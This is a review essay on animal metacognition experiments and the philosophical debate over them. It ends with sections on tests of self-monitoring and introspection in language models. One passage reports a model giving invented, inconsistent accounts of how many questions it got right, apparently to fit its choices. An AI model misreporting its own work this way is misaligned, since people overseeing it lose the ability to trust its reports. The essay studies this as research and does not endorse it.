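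Belger and Bräuer (2018), in *Metacognition in dogs*, suspected that training was part of the problem. A dog that has learned to press a lever for food may press it automatically, whatever it knows, so they hid food or a favourite toy behind one of two V-shaped fences instead. Before walking round a fence to fetch the reward, a dog could look or sniff through a narrow gap at the corner. Eaton and colleagues report that the 48 dogs looked through the gap more often when they had not seen where the reward was hidden. This matches the basic result in apes, and response competition could explain it in the same way, because a dog that has seen where its toy went has a reason to run straight there.

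Eaton and colleagues tested one arctic fox, a species that has to remember where it buried food. He looked no more often when he had not seen the hiding than when he had, but one animal is weak evidence about foxes in general.

### Capuchins that learn "middle" but rarely decline

Tufted capuchin monkeys learn many laboratory tasks well but have done poorly on these tests. In a study by Paukner and colleagues, capuchins looked into transparent tubes, whose contents they could already see, and into bent opaque tubes, where looking could never reveal the food. In a later study, three of five capuchins looked reliably less often after watching the food being hidden. But when researchers made it harder to look, capuchins looked less whether or not they had seen the food go in, whereas apes and macaques mainly gave up unnecessary looks.

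*Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys* sets a stricter standard for metacognition than looking more when information is missing. An animal that knows *what* it is missing should search in a way that could provide that information. Capuchins that peer into bent tubes do not meet this standard, but they might just enjoy looking or not understand how bent tubes work.

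Capuchins are also reluctant to decline tests. Beran, Smith and colleagues (2009), in *The psychological organization of "uncertainty" responses and "middle" responses*, gave six capuchins two versions of a task in which monkeys judge whether a display is sparse or dense. One version had a third response that earned a reward for displays near the middle of the scale, and the other had a third response that let the monkey decline them. The capuchins used the "middle" response but almost never declined. When the researchers matched the pace and rewards of the two versions more closely, five of the six monkeys did the same, and the sixth also declined sensibly.

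This is a problem for one associative account, in which macaques decline because they have learned to attach a third response to middling displays. Capuchins should be able to learn the same thing, since the "middle" version shows that they can tell which displays are middling, yet they do not decline them. For macaques, then, declining is probably more than a third category like "sparse" and "dense".

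The result is easier to reconcile with the response-strength model that Smith's group fitted to the macaque Murph. In that model the pull towards declining is constant, so declining does not depend on recognising middling displays. With Murph's sensitivity to errors, the pull of the better answer never falls below exp(−0.101 × 50), or about 0.006, because the better of two answers is wrong at most half the time. A capuchin that was like Murph in every other way, but whose pull towards declining was below 0.006 instead of his 0.108, would therefore never decline. The model allows for this but does not explain why the pull should be so weak in capuchins.

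A greater tolerance for risk could explain why capuchins don't decline more often. When declining earns nothing and there are only two possible answers, a capuchin that dislikes time-outs less than it likes food should always answer, however unsure it is. With six answers, a guess succeeds one time in six, so declining becomes worthwhile once an error is more than a fifth as bad as a reward is good. When researchers changed the rewards, capuchins declined more often on trials where they were likely to fail, though still not very often.

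Risk tolerance could thus hide uncertainty monitoring in capuchins. It also weakens the comparison with macaques, which may decline more often partly because they dislike time-outs more. But it does not explain the tubes results. Looking into a transparent tube takes effort without reducing risk, and a risk-tolerant animal should still skip useless looks before useful ones. The tubes task is therefore better evidence than the decline test that capuchins differ from macaques, unless the capuchins were paying less attention to the hiding.

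The difference is smaller in memory tests. Fujita found that two capuchins declined tests more often after longer waits, and one was more accurate on tests it chose than on forced ones. Both still accepted many tests they were likely to fail.

### Chimpanzees that walk to the food dispenser

In 2015, Beran and colleagues measured chimpanzees' confidence without using a decline option or a betting icon. A chimpanzee took a memory test on a computer, and a machine some distance away delivered food if the answer was right. The computer gave no feedback before the delivery, and the chimpanzee lost the food if it did not reach the machine in time, so it had to set off before knowing whether it had earned any.

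The chimpanzees left for the machine more often after right answers than after wrong ones. Children aged three to five did the same in a similar experiment. Response competition cannot easily explain this, because the chimpanzees had already answered when they decided whether to leave.

The chimpanzee, like the rats that Lak and colleagues kept waiting for water, may be acting only on how likely it is to get its reward. It could estimate that from how well a picture matched its memory, or from how quickly it had answered. But the behaviour needs little training, so it is less likely to depend on cues learned over a long period.

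In a 2020 study, capuchins also showed some confidence in this kind of test, though their movements tracked their accuracy less precisely than the chimpanzees' did. This supports the view that decline tests underestimate capuchins. A test in which the animal walks to collect food suits a risk-taking animal better than one in which it must give up a chance of food.

### Changing a choice when the evidence changes

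In 2022, O'Madagain and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees would question a choice they had already made. A chimpanzee saw food through windows in two boxes and chose the box that seemed to hold the larger piece. The experimenter then turned the boxes to show a second window in each. Lenses in the windows could make food look larger or smaller, so the second view sometimes contradicted the first. The chimpanzee could then look in from the top before making its final choice.

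Chimpanzees looked in from the top when the two views conflicted. Five-year-old children did so too, but three-year-olds did not.

An animal that relied only on the latest view would have switched boxes without checking. The chimpanzees must have kept some trace of the earlier view and compared it with the new one, or at least been influenced by both. Response competition is still a possible explanation, because one view favours the left box and the other the right, leaving neither response strong enough to win. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by showing both views at once on some trials, before the chimpanzee has made any choice. If the chimpanzee checked more often when the new view contradicted a choice it had already made, a simple tie between the boxes would not be enough to explain the checking.

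In a second experiment, the disagreement came from a partner, either a chimpanzee or a human child, who had seen what the boxes held and pointed to one. Children of both ages tended to check again when the partner pointed to the box they had not chosen, while chimpanzees ignored the disagreement. O'Madagain and colleagues suggest that solving problems socially may set humans apart. But a chimpanzee that does not take pointing as information about food has no reason to reconsider, so this result does not show that chimpanzees cannot doubt their choices.

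## Being uncertain and knowing that one is uncertain

Among these animals, associative explanations are most likely to fail for Hampton's macaques, because they chose whether to take a memory test before they saw it and usually declined when there had been no picture to remember. Even if those explanations do fail, the monkeys may not have represented anything about their own minds. Forgetting a picture is different from registering that one has forgotten it, and several philosophers and psychologists think that forgetting alone can explain what the monkeys did.

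### Who will come to the meeting

Josef Perner's contrast between being in a state and knowing that one is in it rests on an argument about prediction. In *How to Assess Metacognition in Infants and Animals?*, Perner and Dienes illustrate the argument with an example. To predict whether Ben will come to a meeting, Anna has to work out whether he knows about it, so a correct prediction is some evidence that she can think about what other people know. But to predict whether she will go herself, she needs to know only that the meeting is taking place. Knowing that she knows this would not improve her prediction.

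The same reasoning applies to the tubes task. An ape that knows where the food is chooses a tube, and an ape that does not know explores. Perner and Dienes ask what the ape would gain by also knowing that it does not know.

This explanation works well for the tubes because the ape's knowledge already favours one tube, and without that knowledge nothing stops the ape from looking around. It works less well for Hampton's task. A monkey that remembers a flower has a reason to touch the flower, but there is no flower on the screen when it chooses between the two icons. It has to touch one icon whether it remembers a flower or a boat, and the other when it remembers nothing. Something must therefore connect any memory with the same icon, and Perner and Dienes do not explain what.

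### Declining as a judgement of risk

In 2008 Peter Carruthers argued that beliefs and desires of varying strength could explain the animals' choices. He added a gatekeeping mechanism that holds an animal back when two plans are almost equally strong and makes it look for more information. But a mechanism that checks whether a plan is strong enough to act on seems to monitor the animal's thinking, which is what Carruthers wanted to avoid assuming.

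Carruthers and the philosopher J. B. Ritchie proposed an account based on feelings in 2012. Carruthers restated it two years later in *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, and Carruthers and Williams (2019) developed it further in *Comparative Metacognition*. A macaque judging a box near the boundary between sparse and dense illustrates the account.

1. The monkey cannot easily tell whether the box is sparse or dense.
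2. It imagines each thing it could do, which is to answer "sparse", answer "dense" or decline.
3. It foresees how each would turn out, given its experience of the task. Either answer may well bring a time-out, while declining brings the next box.
4. The thought of giving either answer makes it anxious, and declining feels better by comparison.
5. It declines.

On Carruthers's account, the monkey is uncertain about the box and anxious about the time-out, but it has no thought about its own uncertainty. In the same way, a man who comes to an icy path might picture himself falling and take the long way round without thinking about his own mind. This explanation is not associative. Carruthers agrees with much of J. David Smith's criticism of associative explanations and accepts that monkeys make flexible, controlled decisions.

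The account also explains how a monkey could connect any memory with one icon. Carruthers suggests that the monkey follows a rule such as "take the test only if X was on the screen", where X is whatever picture it remembers. If it remembers a flower, it can imagine touching the flower and getting its favourite food, and the same goes for a boat. If it remembers nothing, it has nothing to imagine touching, and the test seems unlikely to bring a reward. Carruthers therefore predicts, as Hampton does, that monkeys will decline the test when there was no sample.

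Carruthers and Ritchie suggested that capuchins are less sensitive to risk than macaques. Their suggestion fits the capuchins' greater use of the decline response in riskier tasks, though it does not rule out that capuchins monitor their uncertainty.

The second prediction, which Carruthers made in 2014, was that people who have trouble thinking about mental states, such as some autistic people, would still decline hard trials sensibly but would judge their own confidence poorly. Nicholson, Williams and colleagues then gave autistic and non-autistic adults a decline task modelled on the monkeys' task and a task in which they rated their confidence. According to Carruthers and Williams, the autistic adults declined trials as well as the others but rated their confidence less accurately. In both groups, performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated.

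Carruthers and Williams argue that if declining and rating used the same monitoring, people who were good at one should have been good at the other. The argument is reasonable, but noisy scores can hide a real correlation. If the true correlation were 0.5 and half the variation in each set of scores were noise, the expected correlation between the scores would be only 0.25, which is hard to tell from zero in a small group.

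The result is also compatible with two separate kinds of metacognition, one for declining and one for explicit judgements. Carruthers and Williams acknowledge this possibility but see little reason to believe it. They add that anyone who believes it must give up the idea that the monkeys' ability was a first step towards human self-knowledge. That conclusion doesn't quite follow, since one ability can grow out of another without the two remaining correlated in adults.

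### Searching as a question about the world

People who look for something usually explain that they did not know where it was and wanted to know. Both reasons are about their own knowledge. Carruthers and Williams think this explanation is mistaken even for people. In their view, curiosity is a feeling directed at a question about the world, such as "where is the food?", not a desire to have knowledge.

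For example, a hungry bird tries to remember where it stored food and fails. This failure prompts the question of where the food is, which drives the bird to search until it has an answer, such as "the food is under that bush". The bird's ignorance causes the search, but the bird does not have to represent its ignorance.

Carruthers and Williams support this with evidence that animals and infants seek answers for their own sake. Pigeons will give up some food to find out sooner whether food is coming. Ten-month-old infants who have seen an object apparently pass through a wall tend to bang it on a surface, as if asking whether it is solid. Infants who have seen an object float in the air tend to drop it, as if asking whether it will fall.

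This account easily explains why Call's apes looked more often when the food was a grape, since an ape that wants the food more should be keener to find it. But capuchins looked into transparent tubes even when they could already see the food, and an animal should stop being curious once it knows the answer. Carruthers and Williams attribute the capuchins' poor results to a habit of trying everything quickly. That may be right, but they came up with the explanation after seeing the results.

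After a long wait, Call's apes often checked the tube where they had seen the food go in. They seem to have already had an answer, so the account has to allow for answers too weak to end the search. The animal then needs some way to tell whether its answer is strong enough, which is close to what other researchers mean by monitoring.

Carruthers and Williams propose a test in which people seek information while doing a second task. They predict that rating one's confidence would disrupt information seeking no more than an equally demanding task that has nothing to do with one's own mind. If it were more disruptive, that would suggest that people monitor themselves when they decide to look something up.

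### Feelings that guide thinking without concepts

The philosopher Joëlle Proust agrees that animals probably have no thoughts about their thoughts, but she thinks they can monitor their thinking through procedural metacognition, which relies on feelings instead of concepts (*From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, 2019).

Her account draws on Asher Koriat's experiments with people. People judge whether they will remember something mostly by how their minds handled it, such as how long an answer took to come and how many alternatives came with it. For example, someone trying to name the capital of Australia may find that "Sydney" and "Canberra" both come slowly to mind. Their doubt comes from the slowness and the competition between the names, not from anything they know about Australia.

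According to Proust, people are not aware of the processes that turn these cues into a feeling, but they are aware of the feeling and can use it to decide what to do. The feeling is more like "this is difficult" than "I am ignorant". Learning from reward also has a role, because an animal that felt confident but was wrong can adjust how confident it feels the next time its mind works in that way. So Proust does not accept that a reward-learning explanation rules out metacognition.

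Some of Proust's evidence comes from children. In a 2013 study by Markus Paulus, Proust and Beate Sodian, children of about three and a half learned to pair animals with objects. When asked how confident they were, their answers were unrelated to whether they were right. But when they had remembered correctly, they looked longer at smiling faces that stood for high confidence.

In 2016, Louise Goupil and Sid Kouider had infants of 12 and 18 months point to the box where they thought a toy was, and measured how long they searched for it. The toy was in a hidden pocket that the infants could not reach. How long they searched depended both on whether they had pointed to the right box and on how long they had waited to point. Proust argues that if the infants had acted only on the strength of their memory, only the wait should have mattered. But memories vary in strength among trials with the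 same wait, and stronger memories should lead to both correct pointing and longer searching. The result is therefore weaker evidence of monitoring than she suggests.

### Does every cat have metacognition?

The main objection to procedural metacognition is that it might include almost everything animals do. When a person reaches for a cup, the brain predicts where the hand should be, compares this with where it is, and corrects the movement. A cat about to jump across a gap judges whether it can reach the other side. Perner and Dienes worry that if monitoring and control are enough, both would count as metacognition, a result they call "pan-metacognition".

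Proust replies that metacognition controls activities that aim at information, such as remembering or perceiving. The cat wants to know whether it can make the jump, rather than whether it has enough information to decide. She adds that an animal can act on a feeling of doubt or ignore it, whereas automatic corrections in a movement happen without the animal's involvement.

The first part of this reply is stronger. It excludes the cat and the cup but still includes Hampton's macaques, which had to decide whether to take a memory test. The second part depends on the animal having conscious feelings, and Proust's argument for these is open to doubt. She points out that animals combine their uncertainty with the size of a reward, and thinks they need feelings as a common currency for comparing the two. In the experiment by Zakrzewski and colleagues, for example, monkeys collected tokens that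 they would lose if they made an error, and they were more likely to cash them in before a hard judgement when they had many. But a model like that of Jozefowiez and colleagues also combines uncertainty with reward size, and nobody would say that it has feelings.

Proust and Carruthers agree more than their terms suggest. Both think that animals act on feelings without representing them as states of mind, and Proust says that Carruthers's account of curiosity might come close to her own if he explained how an animal judges how much information it lacks. They still disagree about what the feelings concern, since Carruthers thinks the monkey's anxiety is about missing a reward, while Proust thinks it reflects how well the monkey's own perception or memory is working.

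Carruthers and Williams argue that having a memory just is acting differently with it than without it, so nothing metacognitive is involved in doing so. But silencing area 9 of the frontal cortex in Miyamoto's macaques impaired their bets on the early pictures without impairing their memory of them, so betting well on a memory must take more than having it.

Proust's account predicts this, because it holds that different processes produce confidence and the answer. Carruthers can say that weighing the risk of a bet is also a separate process. But a general ability to weigh risks should serve bets on all the pictures, so he has to explain why silencing area 9 affected bets on the early pictures, while silencing area 6 affected bets on the last one. He might suggest that each area supplies a different kind of memory to a shared judgement of risk. The areas would then also have to supply information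 about how strong each memory is, which is much of what Proust means by monitoring.

### Private cues

In a 2009 review, Hampton compared seven experiments, or groups of similar ones, and asked whether cues in the surroundings, the animal's own behaviour or response competition could explain each result. Introspection, by which he means perceiving one's own mental states, was a possible explanation for all seven. His own 2001 experiment was the only one for which all three alternatives seemed unlikely or impossible, so he tentatively concluded that the monkeys in it had introspected.

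But his list leaves out another possibility. On Carruthers's account, the monkey uses a private cue, its memory of the picture, but thinks only about the picture and the food. An animal can use a private memory without perceiving it *as* a memory, just as a person can act on a belief without thinking about the belief. The trials with no sample do not distinguish between these explanations, because Hampton, Carruthers, Proust and Perner would all expect the monkeys to decline.

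Hampton's best reply is that his monkeys responded to something that all their memories had in common. He used new pictures every day but the same icon for all of them. If a pigeon learned to peck a key whenever a light of any colour came on, we would say that it had learned about light. Similarly, the monkeys seem to have learned about the presence of a memory. Carruthers can reply that every memory also came with the prospect of food. The monkeys' choices alone may never show which of the two they responded to, since a monkey learns to use the icon only because it leads to food.

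The macaques' illusion about high-contrast pictures is harder to explain on Hampton's view than on Proust's. Hampton takes it to mean that choices and confidence draw on partly different information, but if so, the monkey's access to its memory is less direct than the word "introspection" suggests. The illusion is expected on Proust's account, in which ease of processing produces confidence.

In *Studies of Primate Metacognition are Relevant to Determining What Form Introspection Could*, Englund and Beran argue that primates' responses target their current mental states and help control the animals' behavior. But they are agnostic about whether the animals represent those states as mental states, and suspect that researchers may never be able to find out.

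They think some of the best evidence may come from a test of self-control. Chimpanzees watched food pile up and could take it at any time, but once they took it, no more arrived. Three of four chimpanzees played with toys more in this situation than when the food was out of reach and they had to wait. The toys were available in both situations, so the chimpanzees may have been distracting themselves because they expected to give in to temptation. This is closer to self-knowledge than declining a test, because the chimpanzees had to anticipate their own behaviour. But as in the case of Anna and the meeting, an animal might anticipate what it will do without thinking about its mind. The chimpanzees may also have played more because having food within reach made them restless.

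### Above and about

Smith's argument for a controlled process does not depend on private cues. Its best support is the 2013 experiment in which a second task made macaques decline less often but hardly affected their "sparse" and "dense" answers. In *Executive-attentional uncertainty responses by rhesus macaques (Macaca mulatta)*, Smith, Coutinho and colleagues considered this result consistent with the idea that declining is a basic sign of uncertainty monitoring.

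Carruthers accepts that the process is controlled but denies that this makes it metacognitive, because one process can control another without representing it. Carruthers and Williams give the example of the attention system, which monitors sights and sounds that we are ignoring and alerts us when one of them matters. A woman reading in a café looks up when somebody says her name. Her attention system has detected the name, but it has not represented the fact that she was hearing it.

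This is a good objection to treating controlled processing as enough for metacognition. Carruthers's own explanation of the result is that imagining several actions and their outcomes takes working memory. But if monkeys chose every response by imagining outcomes, the second task should have disrupted the "sparse" and "dense" responses as well. He needs to add that monkeys give those responses more or less automatically and imagine outcomes only when the judgement is hard.

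The result is a slight problem for Proust too, since feelings that arise automatically should persist during a second task. She can say that the monkeys still felt doubtful but were too busy to act on it. Smith has to explain why honeybees decline difficult choices, because few people would credit a bee with the kind of controlled processing he has in mind. He could reasonably say that the bees were doing something simpler, but then declining is not by itself a sign of controlled processing.

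### People rely on indirect cues too

Smith's group has argued that macaques probably feel unsure when they decline a trial, since people decline the same trials and give feeling unsure as their reason. Carruthers and Williams reply that people are practised at explaining others' behaviour and may be explaining their own in the same way, after the fact. Even if people did notice their uncertainty when they declined, they may have declined because they were uncertain, not because they noticed it. The autism study supports this, but only if its decline task involved no monitoring.

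They also argue that human metacognition is too poor to be an ancient ability. It is only weakly accurate, develops late in childhood and varies between cultures. If it were ancient, evolution should have had time to improve it, and reason to, because humans depend heavily on learning. But the evidence they cite is largely about explicit judgements. If procedural metacognition is separate, as Proust thinks, it could be old and fairly accurate while the explicit kind is recent and unreliable.

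People judge their own confidence using indirect cues, such as how quickly they answer, how familiar a question seems, or how easy something was to read. A standard for animal metacognition that ruled out such cues would also rule out much of what psychologists call metacognition in people.

Using an indirect cue is not always metacognition. A man who is slow to recall a colleague's name may avoid greeting her, much as a monkey can learn to decline a test after hesitating. He may also conclude that he has forgotten her name, look it up before their next meeting and write it down because he expects to forget it again. He has then used the same cue to reach a conclusion about his memory, which can guide many different actions. A monkey that used the cue to decline tests, ask for hints and place bets, without having to learn each separately, would be closer to the man who drew this conclusion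 than a monkey that could only decline.

*Submetacognition* (2026), a conference paper, applies the sceptical argument to people. It builds on the psychologist Cecilia Heyes's explanation of how an ape could deceive a rival by tracking where the rival is looking, with no idea of what the rival is thinking. The paper argues that people, too, rarely or never need to represent their own mental states to act flexibly, because they can work out what they think from their own behaviour.

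Two of the macaque experiments suggest that animals do not always judge their confidence by how quickly they answered. Miyamoto's monkeys did not bet according to their speed, and Cai and colleagues' monkeys seem to have relied on it only after a magnetic pulse had disrupted a better source of confidence.

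## Language models in games built on animal experiments

Unlike a macaque, a language model can answer in words when someone asks how sure it is, but its training makes the answer weak evidence about the model. Developers train a language model to predict the next word across a large share of everything people have written, including many descriptions of people doubting, forgetting and feeling sure. They then train it to give responses that people like, a stage called post-training. The model can therefore write "I'm not certain about this one" wherever a person probably would have.

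Most readers would guess that a stranger doesn't know the exact length of an obscure song, so they could write the stranger's doubtful reply without knowing anything about the stranger's memory. A model could write its own doubtful reply the same way. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, calls models "almost preternaturally ill-suited to trustworthy self reports".

Ackerman borrowed an approach from animal researchers, who have never had self-reports to rely on. In Ackerman's two games, a model does well only if it uses information about its own knowledge, and describing that knowledge doesn't help. Ackerman tested seventeen models released between February 2024 and August 2025 by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others.

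### The Delegate Game

The first game has three stages.

1. The model takes a baseline test of 447 graduate-level science questions and 500 questions about obscure facts. Each set has a multiple-choice version and a short-answer version.
2. The game opens with a record of 50 questions. For each one, the model sees its own earlier answer, without a mark, and whether a teammate got the question right.
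3. The model then gets new questions. It can answer each one or pass it to the teammate, and its goal is to get as many right answers as possible for the team.

If the model's chance of being right on a question is *p* and the teammate's accuracy is *t*, the model should delegate whenever *p* is less than *t*. Suppose a model gets 95% right on two fifths of the questions and 20% right on the rest, which makes 50% overall, and its teammate also gets 50%. The team will score 68% if the model delegates exactly the questions it is bad at, but only 50% if it delegates the same number at random.

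The Delegate Game includes a teammate to discourage imitation. A model that passes on a question may only be reproducing how a typical person would feel about it, but there is less human writing to imitate about when to hand a question to a teammate with a known record. Ackerman also tried a simpler "Pass Game", much closer to the animals' decline test, in which a right answer earned a point, a wrong one lost a point and the model could pass. The models' choices followed the general difficulty of the questions more closely in the Pass Game than in the Delegate Game.

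### Surface signs of difficulty

A model could still delegate sensibly by looking for signs that a question is hard. Ackerman therefore measured several such signs:

- the subject of the question and the type of answer it called for
- the difficulty that people had assigned to it, for the science questions
- its length and its share of characters that are not letters
- the model's own estimate, where available, of how many college-educated people would get it right.

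Ackerman then calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities are related after removing whatever the other measured quantities can predict. Even after this correction, many models were more likely to answer the questions they had got right on the baseline test. The link was weak. The partial correlation was at most 0.3 across all the models and question sets, so baseline correctness accounted for at most about 9% (0.3 squared) of the remaining variation in choices.

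Correctness is a rough stand-in for confidence, because a model can be sure and wrong. For some models Ackerman could use the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible answers on the baseline test. Their spread can be summed up as entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

With four options, a model that gives each a probability of 25% has an entropy of 2 bits, and one that gives 97% to one option and 1% to each of the others has about 0.24 bits. Most of these models were more likely to delegate the questions on which their entropy had been high. The partial correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model, which means that entropy accounted for about a quarter of the remaining variation. The models have no access to these probabilities when they choose, but an earlier stage of the computation may carry similar information.

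Surface features of the questions often predicted the models' choices at least as well as correctness or entropy did, and the models often misused them. Nearly 30% of the features reliably associated with delegating were also associated with *better* performance on the baseline test. For example, several models tended to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on those.

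These signs work like the stimulus cues in the animal experiments. Templer's macaques could have declined whenever the raisins were under a far cup, and a model can delegate whenever the answer is a number. An animal can learn such a habit from rewards during the experiment, but the models got no feedback on their own answers, so they must have learned their habits in training.

Hampton's warning that there is no obvious limit to the possible public cues applies with more force here, because the whole question is public. Someone who knew which subjects a model handles badly could predict many of its errors by reading the questions, and Ackerman could remove only the features on the list. A better check is whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than an outsider can. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) describe a 2024 experiment by Felix Binder and colleagues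 in which a model, after extra training, predicted its own behaviour better than another model with the same information did. They point out that the model might have done this by running its usual computation rather than by representing that computation.

Response competition is also possible, since a strong candidate answer could crowd out the choice to delegate. In another version of the game, the model had to choose between answering and delegating before it could give an answer. The link with entropy weakened but mostly remained. As in Templer's test of memory for order, the model could still see the question while it decided.

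### The one team that beat its better member

A model that could tell which questions to delegate should have raised its team's score above the better partner's. Only Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, by 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 points on the short-answer factual ones. With 17 models and four question sets, one success could easily be luck, but two successes by the same model on very different sets are less likely to be.

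Most teams scored well below their better member. Some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models were especially reluctant. Like the capuchins that rarely declined, these models may have been able to judge when to delegate but been reluctant to do it. Nearly 30% of the answers models gave during the game also differed from their baseline answers, so their confidence when they chose may have differed from the confidence Ackerman had measured beforehand.

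The game also illustrates why self-reports are unreliable. When Claude Opus 4.1 was allowed to write more than one letter, it explained its choices. The record didn't show whether its own answers were correct, yet it claimed in one explanation to have got 11 of the 50 questions right, in others 32 right, and in another 32 wrong, the same as its teammate. It delegated after claiming 11 right and answered the question itself after the other claims, so it may have invented the scores to fit its choices.

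### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's second game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the baseline test and is told, truthfully or not, that its previous answer was wrong. It has to give a different answer without seeing the previous one, so it needs to work out what it would have answered and avoid that.

Models sometimes change their answers even when they haven't been told they were wrong, so Ackerman compared this with a version in which the model was told only that its earlier response had been lost and that it should choose again. If a model changes 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 50% after being told it was wrong, it has gained 30 of a possible 80 percentage points, for a score of 0.375. Many models scored above zero, but the best scored only about 0.5.

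A model could also change its answers more often without anticipating them. Ackerman considered three other strategies, each of which should leave a trace.

1. It might choose at random. It would then do no better than chance on the questions it had first got wrong. Nearly all the models did better than that.
2. It might pick an option it considers implausible. It would then have no special preference for the option it had ranked second on the baseline test. Most models did prefer that option, but a few did not.
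3. It might make its choices noisier. The entropy of its answers would then rise during the game, and for several models it did.

Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, all from OpenAI, passed every check on both multiple-choice sets. Since models from one company did best, post-training may matter more than general ability.

A first-order explanation is still possible. Suppose the message halves the strength of the leading option. If the top two options have strengths of 45 and 35, the second will win, but if they have strengths of 90 and 5, the first will still win. The model would then switch mainly when it was unsure, as every model did, and usually to its second choice. Halving the leader's strength would often raise the entropy as well, so this explanation fits the three OpenAI models less well than the others.

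### Artificial agents that can decline

Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke (2025), in *Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence*, stayed closer to the original animal procedure. They tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and deep reinforcement-learning agents, which are neural networks that learn from reward. Each system had to tell apart two stimuli that varied in similarity. It received a reward for a right answer and a punishment for a wrong one, and could decline to answer. They measured how often the systems declined as similarity changed, and found "some limited evidence" that the systems monitored their uncertainty.

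The reinforcement-learning agents are a useful comparison for the animal debate because they are known to learn from reward. An agent that declines more often when the stimuli are similar shows only the first standard sign, which the reward-learning models of macaques also show.

### Reading and altering a model's activity

Researchers can examine the internal workings of a language model much more easily than those of a macaque. To turn a text into a reply, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. In 2025 Li Ji-An and colleagues tested whether models could report on their own activations. They adapted neurofeedback, a technique in which people see a live reading of their brain activity and learn to change it.

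In an experiment by Ji-An's team, a model first read short descriptions of actions, some of them morally wrong. For each description, the researchers measured how far the model's activations lay along a chosen direction and labelled the result high or low. In a new session, the model saw some descriptions with their labels and had to predict the labels of others. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a July 2026 survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues, reports that models often did better than chance and could sometimes shift their activations on request. They could do this only for a small subset of directions, which Ji-An's team called a "metacognitive space".

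Singh and colleagues found that the wording of the descriptions was a public cue to the labels in this test. They trained a simple classifier on the numbers that represent the words before the model processes them, and it predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. A reader who had never seen the model's activations could therefore have learned the labels too. When the researchers assigned the labels at random before choosing the direction, which broke the link between the labels and the descriptions' meaning, the model did little better than always guessing the more common label.

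The original success is therefore not evidence that the models consulted their activations. Their failure with random labels does not show that they cannot do so, because a person who can report feeling anxious would also fail to report the activity of an arbitrary set of neurons.

Jack Lindsey's experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by putting something into the model that is not in the text. Researchers can find a pattern of activations that stands for a concept and add it while the model is working. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" in this way and asked whether it detected one. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected about 20% of the injected concepts and almost never reported one when there was none.

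Other researchers have since found the effect in models that anyone can download. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports it in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. It is less clear what such models detect. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald found that two large models could detect that something had been injected but often made up what it was. The most common wrong guess from both models was "apple". Lederman and Mahowald compare these made-up answers with the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's claim that people often invent explanations of their own behaviour.

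The model may therefore register only that something is unusual. Lindsey considered this possibility but noted that the model detected some concepts better than others. Singh and colleagues tested it by adding trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which had seemed to detect injections, often reported an injection on these trials too. When the researchers offered "manipulation of the text" as a third answer, the models still could not tell injections from manipulated prompts.

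These trials serve the same purpose as Templer's second showing of the raisins, but the monkeys on average passed that check and the language models failed theirs. Singh and colleagues say that failing does not rule out monitoring, because a system could register its state without knowing what caused it. They argue that researchers need evidence of one process that represents another, separate process, which the silencing experiments on macaques also tested for.

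Training can greatly improve detection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that Rivera and Africa trained models that detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of concepts not used in training. However, such training may build a narrow detector, much as thousands of trials can teach an animal a response that only looks like monitoring.

### Confidence and changes of mind

Experimenters can erase a language model's answer before asking again, whereas a monkey remembers the answer it gave. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used this method to test whether a model's confidence in its first answer predicts whether it later changes its mind.

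The main subject, Google's Gemma 3 12B, chose between two possible latitudes for a city. The researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options. It was then given advice from another model, along with that model's supposed accuracy, and answered again. Its first answer was either visible at that point or replaced by "xx".

The model changed its mind on 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. It changed more often when its first confidence had been low, even when its first answer was hidden and the advice was blank. The model had never stated that confidence in words, so imitating human descriptions of doubt cannot explain the result. But the model may have been close to the boundary between answers both times. An animal that judges a borderline box twice will also change its answer more often than one that judges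 an easy box twice, even if it does not monitor its own uncertainty.

The model also weighed advice badly. If it is 80% sure of an answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, it should still be about 63% sure:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63.

When its first answer was hidden, the model's confidence moved on average about 2.6 times as far as it should have after opposing advice. In this example, its confidence would fall to about 37%, and the model would switch answers. Even when the adviser was supposedly right only half the time, which makes its advice worthless, the model usually switched unless its first confidence was above 77%.

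Seeing its own answer, by contrast, raised the model's confidence, although it had learned nothing new. In an easy test, the model usually corrected a wrong answer that the researchers had attributed to it, so it was not just copying. Its own earlier words seem to work as a public cue to confidence, as hesitation may for an animal.

### Newer models that keep or withdraw their answers

Later tests mostly support Ackerman's finding that models have a real but weak and uneven metacognitive ability, though different models now show it best. Liu and colleagues describe models' ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones as generally weak to moderate. Larger models tend to do better, but the evidence comes from few models. Long written reasoning can improve a model's answers while making its judgement of them worse.

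*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In five of the six tasks, models could keep or withdraw each answer and choose whether to bet on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6's withdrawal rate was 39.4 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for right ones, and GPT-5.4's was 27.9 points higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept nearly all its answers, and its withdrawal rate was 1.0 point lower for wrong answers. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91–99% of its answers on each task, even though all its answers were right on four of the tasks.

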